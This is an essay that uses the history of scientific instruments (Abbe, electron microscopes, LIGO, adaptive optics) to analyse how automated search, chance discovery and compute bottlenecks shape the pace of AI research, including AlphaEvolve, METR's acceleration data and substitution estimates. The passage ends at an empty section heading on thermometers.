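Until the 1860s, microscope makers improved their lenses mostly by trial and error. Carl Zeiss, an instrument maker in Jena, recruited the physicist Ernst Abbe in 1866 to calculate the designs instead. Abbe's first calculated lenses were a disappointment. To reduce distortion he had narrowed the cone of light that they accepted, and they showed less detail than lenses made the old way. Working out why led him to a theory of how microscopes form images, which he published in 1873, and to a limit on what they can show:

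d = λ / (2n sin α)

Here d is the smallest separation the microscope can resolve, λ the wavelength of the light, n the refractive index of the material between lens and specimen, and α half the angle of the cone. Designers now knew they could resolve finer detail by widening the cone, putting oil between the lens and the specimen, or using a shorter wavelength. With visible light, d can't go much below 200 nanometres, however good the lens is.

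The electron microscope, which got past this limit, also started from theory. In 1926 Hans Busch calculated that a magnetic coil would focus electrons much as a glass lens focuses light. Ernst Ruska and Max Knoll built the first electron microscope in Berlin in 1931, and Ruska's 1933 version showed finer detail than any light microscope. They had assumed that Abbe's limit wouldn't apply to electrons, which they thought of as particles. Ruska later recalled being disappointed to learn that electrons also have a wavelength, until he worked out that it was about 100,000 times shorter than that of light.

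So only some turns of the loop depended on luck. Abbe and Ruska both had surprises, but these concerned what they were trying to improve, so they could hardly have missed them. Even in the X-ray case, only the discovery of the rays was an accident, and Laue and the Braggs planned the steps that followed. Luck matters most when an instrument first reveals something, and much less when people explain it or design the next instrument.

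### Where surprises come from

In *Cosmic Discovery* (1981), the astrophysicist Martin Harwit argued that astronomers can expect surprises even though they can't predict any particular one. He listed 43 major cosmic phenomena, such as pulsars and quasars, and examined how people had found them. Many turned up soon after a new kind of instrument came into use, often one that came from military or commercial work. Harwit described observations by their wavelength and by how finely they separate directions, times and colours. An instrument that goes beyond the existing range in any of these is likely to reveal something new. Jansky's antenna located sources at a wavelength no astronomer had used, and Penzias and Wilson could measure the total noise from the sky more accurately than anyone before them.

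Harwit also estimated how many phenomena were left to find. Some had been discovered twice, through two unrelated kinds of observation. Frequent repeats would have suggested that astronomers had already found nearly everything, but they were rare enough for Harwit to conclude that most phenomena were still undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a later catch.

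Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, sorts lucky discoveries from across science into four types. He started with 118 examples he found in the archive of the sociologist Robert Merton, and classified each by whether the researchers were trying to solve a particular problem and whether they solved that problem or another one. He names the types after people who wrote about them.

| | The discovery solves the original or an existing problem | The discovery solves a different or later problem |
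|---|---|---|
| **Researchers had a particular problem in mind** | Mertonian: Charles Goodyear wanted heat-resistant rubber and got it when a mixture of rubber and sulphur touched a hot stove | Walpolian: doctors investigating a mustard-gas explosion noticed falling white-cell counts, which led to chemotherapy |
| **Researchers had no particular problem in mind** | Bushian: Constantin Fahlberg was studying the chemistry of sugar when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands, which was saccharin | Stephanian: Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask that cracked without falling apart, and later used the effect to make safety glass |

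The discoveries by Jansky and by Penzias and Wilson are of Yaqub's Walpolian type. Yaqub also describes four ways luck can operate: a theory makes an odd result stand out, someone is well placed to notice it, somebody makes a mistake, or a network of people connects the result with its explanation. At Bell in the 1960s, the switch, a suspected equipment fault, Peebles's theory and Burke's phone call all played a part.

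Neither Yaqub nor Harwit measured how often better instruments depend on luck. Yaqub collected discoveries that somebody had called serendipitous, so we can't use them to estimate what share of discoveries were lucky. Harwit tried to include every major phenomenon, which makes his list a fairer sample, but it covers only astronomy and counts phenomena, not improvements to instruments. His argument does suggest that a hundred observations of a new kind are worth more than a hundred extra observations of an old kind.

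### A hundred times as many experiments

The number of chance discoveries per year is roughly

N × a × r,

where N is the number of trials per year, a the probability that a trial produces a real anomaly, and r the probability that somebody recognises it. At Bell, r was the factor that changed. The excess noise was there in 1959, but nobody recognised it until 1965.

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments a year and five of them show a real effect that nobody expected. Another 50 give odd results because of bugs or faulty equipment, and the staff can't tell which are which without investigating. If they have time to investigate 22 of the 55, they will find 40% of the real effects on average, or two chance discoveries a year.

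Now suppose AI runs a hundred times as many experiments.

| Experiments per year | Odd results | Odd results investigated | Share of real anomalies recognised | Chance discoveries per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55 | 22 | 40% | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5,500 | 22 | 0.4% | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5,500 | 220 | 4% | 20 |
| 100,000 | 5,500 | 2,200 | 40% | 200 |

If the staff still investigate only 22 odd results, the hundredfold increase in experiments adds no chance discoveries, because the likelihood of recognizing each one falls by the same factor. If AI also does the investigating and is as good at it as people were, discoveries rise a hundredfold and the yearly total depends much less on luck. A laboratory that averages two chance discoveries a year will have none in about one year in seven, while one that averages 200 will usually have between 170 and 230.

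The table assumes a stays the same. Harwit's argument implies it will fall if the extra experiments are just small variations on earlier ones.

Machine learning has also had accidental discoveries. In *Grokking* (2022), Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on simple arithmetic with remainders, showing them some of the answers and testing them on the rest. On one task, a network memorised its training examples within 1,000 steps but did badly on new ones. After nearly a million steps, it was getting the new ones right too. Power has said the team discovered this because someone went on holiday and forgot to stop a run. Researchers usually stop training when the test score no longer improves, and a search program following the same rule would have ended the run hundreds of thousands of steps too early. Efficient search can therefore reduce a, by ending trials that would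 eventually have produced something odd.

Researchers have since studied this delayed generalisation a great deal, but it hasn't visibly changed how companies train large models. Another surprise had bigger consequences. In 2017 Alec Radford and two colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that a single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, although nobody had trained it to do so. They had hoped that prediction would teach the network something useful, so Yaqub would probably call this discovery Mertonian. The following year Radford and others built the first GPT model, which also learned from predicting text. This completed one turn of the AI research loop, and the surprise seems to have contributed to it.

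### AlphaEvolve and the automatic score

Some AI systems no longer need a person to recognise a good result. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe, improves computer programs in a process modelled on evolution:

1. A person writes code that scores any proposed solution, supplies a starting program and marks the parts that may change.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from its database and shows them, often with their scores, to a language model.
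3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the new program and scores it. It can begin with easy tests, to get rid of bad programs cheaply.
5. Promising programs go into the database, which keeps a variety of approaches as well as the highest scorers, and the cycle starts again.

Two models share step 3. A fast one proposes many changes, and a stronger one occasionally proposes better ones.

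Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method that also works for larger matrices was 56 years old and needed 49. AlphaEvolve also found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

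AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Google's Gemini models, which it runs on. It made one of the core training routines 23% faster on average, which shortened training by 1%. The routine must therefore have taken up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that the feedback takes months. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that chip designers were using the system regularly and that it had improved the rules for temporary data storage in two days, a job that used to take people months. The report is a company's list of its own successes, and it doesn't estimate their combined effect on how fast Gemini improves.

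In the model, AlphaEvolve greatly increases N and makes r close to one for anything that raises the score, but close to zero for anything else. A search for a quieter telephone line would have scored Jansky's hiss as a defect and moved to another wavelength. AlphaEvolve therefore replaces luck in finding a good solution to a known problem, but not in coming across a new problem.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which tests AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, provides better evidence than the company's list because it reports failures too. Running more searches in parallel produced good results sooner but used more computing in total. Runs with only the strongest language model sometimes did worse than runs that included a cheaper one, possibly because the cheaper model's ideas, though worse, were different, so some randomness still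 seems useful.

People still did much of the recognising. On one geometry problem, AlphaEvolve produced a construction so complicated that another AI system struggled to analyse it. The mathematicians saw a simpler idea in it, worked it out by hand and beat the previous record. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve did poorly until they told it that a much better solution was possible, and then it found one. It also did better when an expert in the problem wrote the instructions. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that it excels at finding results that were already within reach of current mathematics but that people had missed for lack of time.

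Georgiev and colleagues usually took no more than a few hours to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which goals and hidden constraints would lead it to valid solutions. Both can be true because a first version of a score can take an afternoon and a good one much longer. People can also use what they learn on one problem for the next, and Georgiev and colleagues noticed that they improved with practice.

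### Has discovery sped up?

If automated search were replacing luck on a large scale, discoveries should be arriving faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, from August 2026, looks for changes of slope in public records from January 2026, when AI's effect might start to show. The clearest acceleration is in finding security flaws in software. Developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in 2025 and 36 in roughly the first half of 2026. For the encryption software OpenSSL, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August. However, most of the cURL flaws were minor in both years, and the number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit has grown much more slowly.

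Mathematics has probably accelerated as well, though this is harder to measure. New papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but a paper isn't necessarily a discovery. AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. These solutions are better evidence than the number of papers, because nobody could have chosen the problems to suit the AI.

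METR found no clear change of slope in seven records of optimisation:

- the time needed to train a small language model (nanoGPT) to a fixed standard
- the time needed to train an image classifier on a standard set of pictures (CIFAR-10)
- the compression of a fixed extract from Wikipedia
- the speed of Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems
- the best known solutions to a public library of such problems (MIPLIB)
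- the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware
- the matrix-multiplication exponent, which describes how the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size

METR calls this a puzzle, and the model makes it harder to explain, because a faster program is as easy to recognise as a working attack, so r should be high in both cases. The two cases may differ in a, since old software contains many flaws that nobody has looked for, while competitors have been working on most of these optimisation problems for years. METR also suggests other explanations, including heavy spending on the search for security flaws and secrecy about better training methods.

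The seven records are also less informative than they look. The compression record hasn't changed since October 2023, and Gurobi reports its speed only once a year, so neither could show an acceleration by August. METR had AI agents collect the data and expects that some mistakes remain.

One of the seven has since changed sharply. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the matrix-multiplication exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved that part themselves. The November paper adds a proof that no method can do better. Six human improvements between 2010 and 2024 had lowered the best known value by 0.0024, to about 2.3713. The drop to 2.25 is about 0.12, some fifty times as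 large. METR was right that the record showed no acceleration as of August, but the flat record was a poor guide to the next result. Mathematicians had been trying to determine the exponent for more than fifty years, so the result wasn't a lucky find like Jansky's.

The exponent has had little practical effect so far, because the earlier record-setting methods save time only on impossibly large tables. The nanoGPT record is more relevant to AI research. Its training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, and as of August 2026, five contributions credited to AI accounted for a fairly small part of the reduction. But progress became steadier from September 2025, and some contributors may have used AI without mentioning it.

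## Decades of hardware and the computing power that AI research needs

Ruska and Knoll built the first electron microscope five years after Busch calculated that a coil could focus electrons. Other instruments took four or five decades, even though physicists understood the principle early. In three of these cases, we can separate the time spent on ideas from the time spent waiting for parts, money and construction.

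### Gravitational waves, 1972 to 2015

In 1972 Rainer Weiss, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote an internal report on detecting gravitational waves with lasers. Others had already suggested the idea. Weiss estimated the size of each disturbance that could drown out the signal, such as laser noise, ground vibration and the jiggling of warm mirrors. A strong wave changes the length of a detector's four-kilometre arm by about one part in 10²¹, or roughly a four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

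For the next eighteen years, groups in the United States, Germany and Scotland built prototypes with arms between 1.5 and 40 metres long and learned to steady lasers and hang mirrors. In 1990 the board of the US National Science Foundation approved the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO). Some astronomers objected to the cost, and construction didn't begin until 1994. LIGO began its first scientific run in 2002.

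LIGO then observed on and off for eight years and detected nothing. Its designers had expected to need a second generation of equipment. Between 2010 and 2015, engineers installed heavier mirrors, glass suspension fibres, a more powerful laser and better protection from vibration. The new detectors were about three times as sensitive, so they could detect sources in 27 times the volume of space. On 14 September 2015, days before the first official run, they recorded a wave from two merging black holes.

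### Electron lenses, 1947 to 1997

In 1936 the physicist Otto Scherzer proved that every ordinary round electron lens bends the outer rays too strongly, which blurs the image. Makers of glass lenses cancel the same error by adding a lens that spreads the light, but no ordinary round electron lens has the opposite error. In 1947 Scherzer listed several ways around the problem, including lenses that aren't round.

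By the mid-1950s, researchers in Germany had built a corrector based on Scherzer's design and shown that it reduced the error. The pictures got no sharper, because vibration and unsteady currents were already blurring them. Groups in Cambridge, Chicago and Darmstadt spent much of the next three decades on correctors that worked in principle but never beat the best ordinary microscopes. A corrector needs many currents to be right at once, and an operator adjusting them by hand struggled to finish before the microscope drifted.

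By the late 1980s many funders had lost interest. Maximilian Haider, Harald Rose and Knut Urban eventually got money from the Volkswagen Foundation, and by 1997 they had a working corrector, which improved the resolution of a commercial microscope from 0.24 to 0.14 nanometres. Ondrej Krivanek and Niklas Dellby got a different design working in Cambridge the same year. Both teams used computers to measure the lens errors and set the currents. Fast computers and digital cameras came from industries unrelated to electron lenses.

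### Adaptive optics, 1953 to 1990

Moving air blurs the image in a telescope. In 1953 the astronomer Horace Babcock proposed measuring the distortion as it happened and cancelling it with a mirror that constantly changed shape. He suggested coating the mirror with a film of oil and shaping the film with an electron beam. The correction has to change hundreds of times a second, and the electronics of the 1950s couldn't update it that fast.

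The US military developed adaptive optics in the 1970s to photograph satellites, and by 1982 it had a system on a 1.6-metre telescope in Hawaii. Much of this work was secret. European astronomers built their own system, which they tested in France in 1989 and on a 3.6-metre telescope in Chile in 1990. In 1991 the US government declassified much of its research, including a way to make an artificial reference star with a laser. Two French astronomers had independently published the same idea in 1985.

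Astronomers got adaptive optics sooner by starting with infrared light, which is easier to correct than visible light. The European system needed only 19 pistons to bend its mirror because it observed in infrared. The number of separately adjustable patches a mirror needs is inversely proportional to wavelength to the power of 2.4, so infrared light at 2.2 micrometres needs about 35 times fewer than visible light at 0.5 micrometres.

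### Where the time went

| | Knowledge | Parts | Money | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave detector, 43 years | Weiss had analysed the main sources of noise by 1972 | Prototypes until about 1990, then better mirrors and suspensions | Approval in 1990, building from 1994 | Eight years, then a five-year rebuild |
| Electron-lens corrector, 50 years | Scherzer had described the solutions by 1947 | Steady currents, digital cameras and fast computers, mostly from the 1980s | Scarce in the 1980s | A few years |
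| Adaptive optics, 37 years | Babcock published the principle in 1953, but later results were secret | Fast sensors and bendable mirrors from the 1970s | Plentiful for the military, scarce for astronomers | A few years |

The delays overlapped, so the columns don't add up exactly. But people didn't spend most of the time looking for the basic idea in any of the three cases. Better reasoning would have helped with the engineering and might have let LIGO skip some of its prototypes. But Scherzer's followers still wouldn't have had a digital camera in 1956, and builders couldn't have poured LIGO's concrete much faster.

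Even so, some of these delays had little to do with physics. Secrecy made two groups solve the same problems in adaptive optics, and committees took years to agree to pay for LIGO. Secrecy and slow funding decisions can delay software projects too. AI companies keep their best methods secret, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's report show.

### Chips as laboratory apparatus

The only hardware a new training method needs is chips to test it on, unlike instruments that need mirrors or vacuum tubes. Computing power plays roughly the same role in AI research as the telescope does in astronomy, because researchers queue for time on it and what they can find out depends on how much time they get.

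Chips have a big advantage over purpose-built scientific instruments because they can be reused for different experiments. The same chips can test a new optimiser in the morning and a new dataset in the afternoon, whereas a gravitational-wave detector can't be turned into a microscope. A company can also start with the chips it already has, so AI research avoids most of the wait for a purpose-built instrument. Researchers must still wait for access to the chips and for big experiments to finish. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 top-end chips for three to five and a half months.

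Final training runs use only a small part of the computing power that goes into AI research. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final training runs of models that it released or announced. The other 90% went to experiments in a broad sense, including tests of new ideas, the generation of artificial training data, and the training of models that OpenAI never released. For comparison, the National Science Foundation had spent about $1.1 billion on LIGO over about 40 years by the time of its first detection.

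The 90% is the share of research computing spending left after subtracting final training runs, so it depends on two uncertain numbers. The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year, and Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the training runs from the outside. But final runs also took a minority of research computing spending at two much smaller Chinese companies. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the companies' stock-market filings and found shares of 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the actual calculations than of spending, because they tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, with more waiting and more failed jobs.

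Companies would hardly spend this much on experiments if their researchers could work out the answers by thinking. But we can't infer from this how much they would spend if their researchers were far better, because a laboratory with mediocre ideas has to test a lot of them, and cheap chips make people less careful about what they run.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Researchers can save chips by testing ideas on small models, much as the astronomers began with infrared light. This works well if an idea helps large models as much as small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) checked whether that was true of the past decade's advances. An earlier estimate was that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

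The researchers took a small modern model, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change in basic design described below, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Even with generous allowances for improvements they didn't test, the total reduction for small models was less than a factor of 100.

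Most of the missing factor seems to come from two changes that help more at larger scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time, to transformers, which compare all the words in a passage at once and are the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352.

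The other change concerned how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more training data. Researchers at OpenAI published a rule for this in 2020, and DeepMind corrected it in 2022. The two rules perform about equally well on small budgets, but at the larger budgets in use by 2023, the corrected rule was 3.7 times as efficient. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the doublings in efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

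If this is right, much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from bigger training runs. The measured progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a company invents nothing and trains the same type of transformer every year, with more computing power each time. Its algorithmic efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with the previous year's design. If the company had a fixed stock of chips, the 63% growth would disappear. For the smallest models, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms gave perhaps a 20-fold gain in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, would deliver.

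The 88% figure is uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the models of 2023 were thousands of times bigger, so a modest error in the measured slope would change the extrapolated factor a lot. The study also stops in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length.

Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that a shortage of computing power could prevent researchers from discovering a good idea as well as from using it. A method that pays off only in large models may look useless in a small one. But I think their own experiment suggests a partial solution.

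Tests of each design in tiny models of several sizes revealed a trend in which the transformer's advantage grew. If such trends are reliable, a company can find the next transformer the same way, without a full-size run. Otherwise, the factor of 352 is also doubtful. These trends can mislead: the mistakes in the 2020 recipe came partly from fitting a trend to models that were too small, and nobody published the correction for two years.

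### A formula for reasoning and experiments

Suppose AI could supply unlimited reasoning while the stock of chips stayed the same. How much faster could research go? Economists often answer questions like this with a *constant-elasticity production function*:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute, and L is the amount of reasoning, by people or by AI. All three are set to 1 at today's level. The weight α, between zero and one, measures how much compute matters relative to reasoning. The important number is ρ, which describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is above zero, compute and reasoning are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for any shortage of the other. If ρ is below zero, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits the pace.

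The limit is easy to calculate. Keep K at 1 and let L grow without end. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and that whole term drops out, which leaves

Y = α^(1/ρ).

With equal weights, α is 0.5, so the ceiling is 0.5⁻¹ = 2 for ρ = −1 and 0.5⁻⁵ = 32 for ρ = −0.2. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson of Forethought, gives these figures. The table adds some values below the ceiling.

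| ρ | Pace with 10 times the reasoning | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |

The top row is Amdahl's law again, for a project that spends half its time on reasoning and half on waiting for experiments. The bottom row is the borderline case, where the formula becomes a product of powers. Tadepalli uses such a model for Anthropic, with progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, a twelvefold increase in labour makes progress 3.9 times as fast even if the company buys no more chips.

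At a ceiling of 32, a year's progress would take only eleven days. But the pace could go no higher, and it will eventually fall if ideas keep getting harder to find. If the inputs to research are complements, growth on fixed hardware could keep accelerating indefinitely only if it would also have done so with a fixed staff of people, and nobody has observed that.

According to Forethought, economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI have used −0.4, an estimate from American manufacturing, to argue that software-only acceleration would end early. Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so an estimate from AI companies themselves would be better.

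### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily computing power can replace researchers. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If chips can easily replace researchers, a company will respond to this change by buying so many more chips that they take up a growing share of its budget. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, that share will shrink.

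The results are given as σ, the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1−ρ). Reasoning and compute are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one. In the simplest version of the estimate, a 1% rise in salaries relative to the price of computing went with a 2.6% rise in compute per employee, so σ is about 2.6. On that estimate, reasoning and compute are strong substitutes, and a fixed supply of compute would not put a ceiling on research output.

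The other version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. As models grow, an experiment near the size of the largest model needs more chips, so it can become more expensive even while each chip gets cheaper. Whitfill and Wu estimated how many near-full-size experiments each company could run by dividing its research compute by the compute it used for training. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra reasoning adds nothing without extra experiments.

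The same 27 observations support both extremes, depending on what researchers are assumed to need. Neither result is solid, because the companies don't publish their research compute and Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute. The estimates wouldn't change if the true ratio was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over time. The assumption affects the second estimate most because, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, it fixes the number of full-size experiments at the same value for every company in every year. That estimate then depends mainly on how staff numbers moved with prices and training compute.

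The first estimate is also more fragile than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They say their alternative calculations give qualitatively similar results, but when they calculate the price of computing differently, σ falls from 2.6 to 0.89, crossing the threshold of one. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

### Davidson's replies

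Davidson accepts that compute could become a bottleneck but expects it to matter late, if at all. His best argument is that researchers need experiments, and better algorithms let them run more on the same chips. If training becomes twice as efficient, they can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The formula holds K fixed, but in practice software progress would increase both inputs. Astronomers have never had this advantage to the same degree, since better image processing gets more out of existing telescopes but doesn't double their number.

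A sceptic can answer that only experiments near full size count, and that these get no cheaper because full size keeps growing. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-full-size experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. Algorithmic progress didn't slow over that period, though it should have if it depended on these experiments.

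The work of Gundlach and colleagues weakens this reply. If much of the measured progress came from old ideas producing larger gains in bigger training runs, progress could have looked steady even while the discovery of new ideas slowed. With fixed hardware, the runs would stop growing and the slowdown would become visible. Researchers may still be able to learn enough from small experiments, as Davidson points out, but the extent to which they can is an open question.

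He also argues that the formula counts only the number of workers, when AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. In a survey he cites, eight people who research AI estimated, in effect, how much faster progress would be if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. Their median guess was six times as fast. This is only a few people's guess, but it fits the earlier doubts about treating many weak researchers as equal to one strong one.

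Davidson also infers ρ from the maximum speed-up he finds plausible. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, since they could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and improve every piece of code. A ceiling above 10 requires ρ above about −0.3, and he settles on a range from −0.2 to 0. This estimate rests more on his intuition about the ceiling than on evidence, so someone who thinks the ceiling is low could get −1 from the same calculation.

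Forethought puts the chance of a very large software-only advance at 10% to 40%. Davidson defines such an advance as a gain equivalent to 100,000 times as much training compute, achieved in under a year on existing hardware. Many sceptics would accept a probability close to the lower end of that range.

### Whether the formula can bear the weight

Davidson's most damaging criticism, which applies to both sides, is that economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of workers to equipment varies by about a factor of two, while forecasts about AI apply it to changes by a factor of a thousand or a million. With equal weights, doubling the amount of reasoning makes research 33% faster if ρ is −1 and 40% faster if ρ is −0.2. Hardly any data could be used to distinguish these speedups, but however much reasoning is added, research can become at most 2 times faster in the first case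 and 32 times faster in the second.

The same problem affects a survey that Cunningham and colleagues propose. They would ask research managers how much more progress they could make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The question is sensible and easy to ask, and the answers would help measure how the loop works now, but they would be of very little use for estimating the ceiling.

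There is also no strong reason to think ρ stays constant. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that it rises over time, because firms that suddenly have plenty of one input find new ways of working that need less of the other. The electron microscope is a loose example. For decades, more effort by skilled operators achieved little, until computers changed how the work was done. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks, but that may be optimistic if finding new ways of working requires experiments.

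Cunningham and colleagues avoid the formula. They think nobody knows the shape of the relationship, because it depends on how much extra intelligence is worth and on how AI differs from people. They prefer to measure the effect of a small improvement in AI at the current point, and to keep measuring it. This method can't predict the ceiling, but those predictions weren't worth much. The formula still shows how much a forecast depends on ρ, and readers can at least check whether a forecaster who states a value is consistent.

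### Chips in 2026

All of these calculations hold hardware fixed, but so far it has grown fast. OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. For 2026, the company has committed to about $50 billion of computing for all purposes, which Epoch AI puts at roughly triple its 2025 budget. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's acceleration over the next year.

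Supply is still tight, however. In June 2026 TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said that demand had exceeded what the company could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Three months later, TSMC was still short of capacity on its most advanced production lines and in the packaging that joins processors to memory (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). TSMC is speeding up its expansion, but a chip factory takes years to build and equip, so in this respect AI research faces delays similar to those LIGO's engineers faced.

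Local opposition can also delay the expansion of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Money could become a constraint too. Most of the world's AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading developers' own frontier work, so these developers can expand their computing for a while by taking a larger share. After that, the whole industry would have to build faster, and its capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

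These are limits on growth. A company that can't get more chips can still run experiments on the ones it bought, though fewer than its researchers would like. This is an important difference from instruments such as LIGO, where a shortage of money or parts before 2002 meant no data at all.

AIs that do research also need chips to run on, which has no parallel in the history of instruments. An AI that thinks for longer uses chips that could have run an experiment, whereas a physicist's thinking takes no time away from the telescope. The capacity for AI thinking is currently growing faster than raw computing capacity. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

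Companies are also moving chips to AI labour. The share of research compute that OpenAI gives to its own coding models has grown a hundredfold, so it must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI cautions in *GPT‑5.6* (2026) that such figures don't measure research progress, but they do show that the company thinks AI labour is now worth a noticeable part of its research compute.

Changes in this share could eventually help settle the argument about ρ. Suppose AI did all the reasoning and a company divided its chips between AI researchers and experiments in the best possible way. With equal weights, the split would start at half and half. If AI researchers then needed only a hundredth as many chips to do the same work, the formula implies that the share for experiments should rise to 91% if ρ is −1, and to 68% if ρ is −0.2. If reasoning and compute are substitutes, that share should fall. Today's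 shift towards AI researchers fits either case, because their share started near zero and people still do much of the reasoning. If AI takes over most of the reasoning and companies begin moving chips back to experiments, that will be a sign that experiments have become the bottleneck.

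## How each loop checks that an improvement is real

People can use a misleading instrument for decades before they know it is misleading. In 1800 the French anatomist Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of the study of tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory because he thought people each saw something different in its blurred images. He had good reason. Biologists were still debating in the 1860s whether certain globules in living material were real, and these turned out to be produced by the microscope.

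Such errors do more harm in a feedback loop than in a single study, because people use each supposed improvement to make the next one.

### Two microscopes with different weaknesses

The easiest way to test a new instrument is to point it at something an old one already shows well. Early electron microscopes had to match the best light microscopes before anyone trusted them with finer detail, as the Cambridge philosopher Hasok Chang explains in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. But people build new instruments to go beyond the range of old ones, where this comparison is impossible. An electron microscope could show large structures correctly and still produce artifacts at smaller scales.

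*Microscopes*, a chapter in a 1983 book by the philosopher Ian Hacking, describes how biologists check that what they see through a microscope is real. Electron microscopes show small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. Richard Skaer, who taught Hacking, expected to prove that the microscope was creating them. He put slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with an electron microscope. He then photographed the same squares with a fluorescence microscope, which picks up light that a stained specimen gives off. The dots were in the same places, and Skaer changed his mind within five minutes.

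The comparison was convincing because the two microscopes had different weaknesses. Passing electrons through a specimen has almost nothing in common with making a stain glow, so the two methods were very unlikely to produce the same false dots. Two electron microscopes of the same make would have agreed just as well, but their agreement would have been much weaker evidence that the dots were real.

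Scientists can check a microscope's pictures without a correct theory of how it works. Physicists once thought that the field-emission microscope showed the shadows of molecules. They later decided that its pictures came from diffraction, but they went on trusting them. By the same reasoning, AI researchers can trust a training method that nobody can explain if they have tested it in ways that don't share the same flaw.

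### Thermometers that corrected themselves

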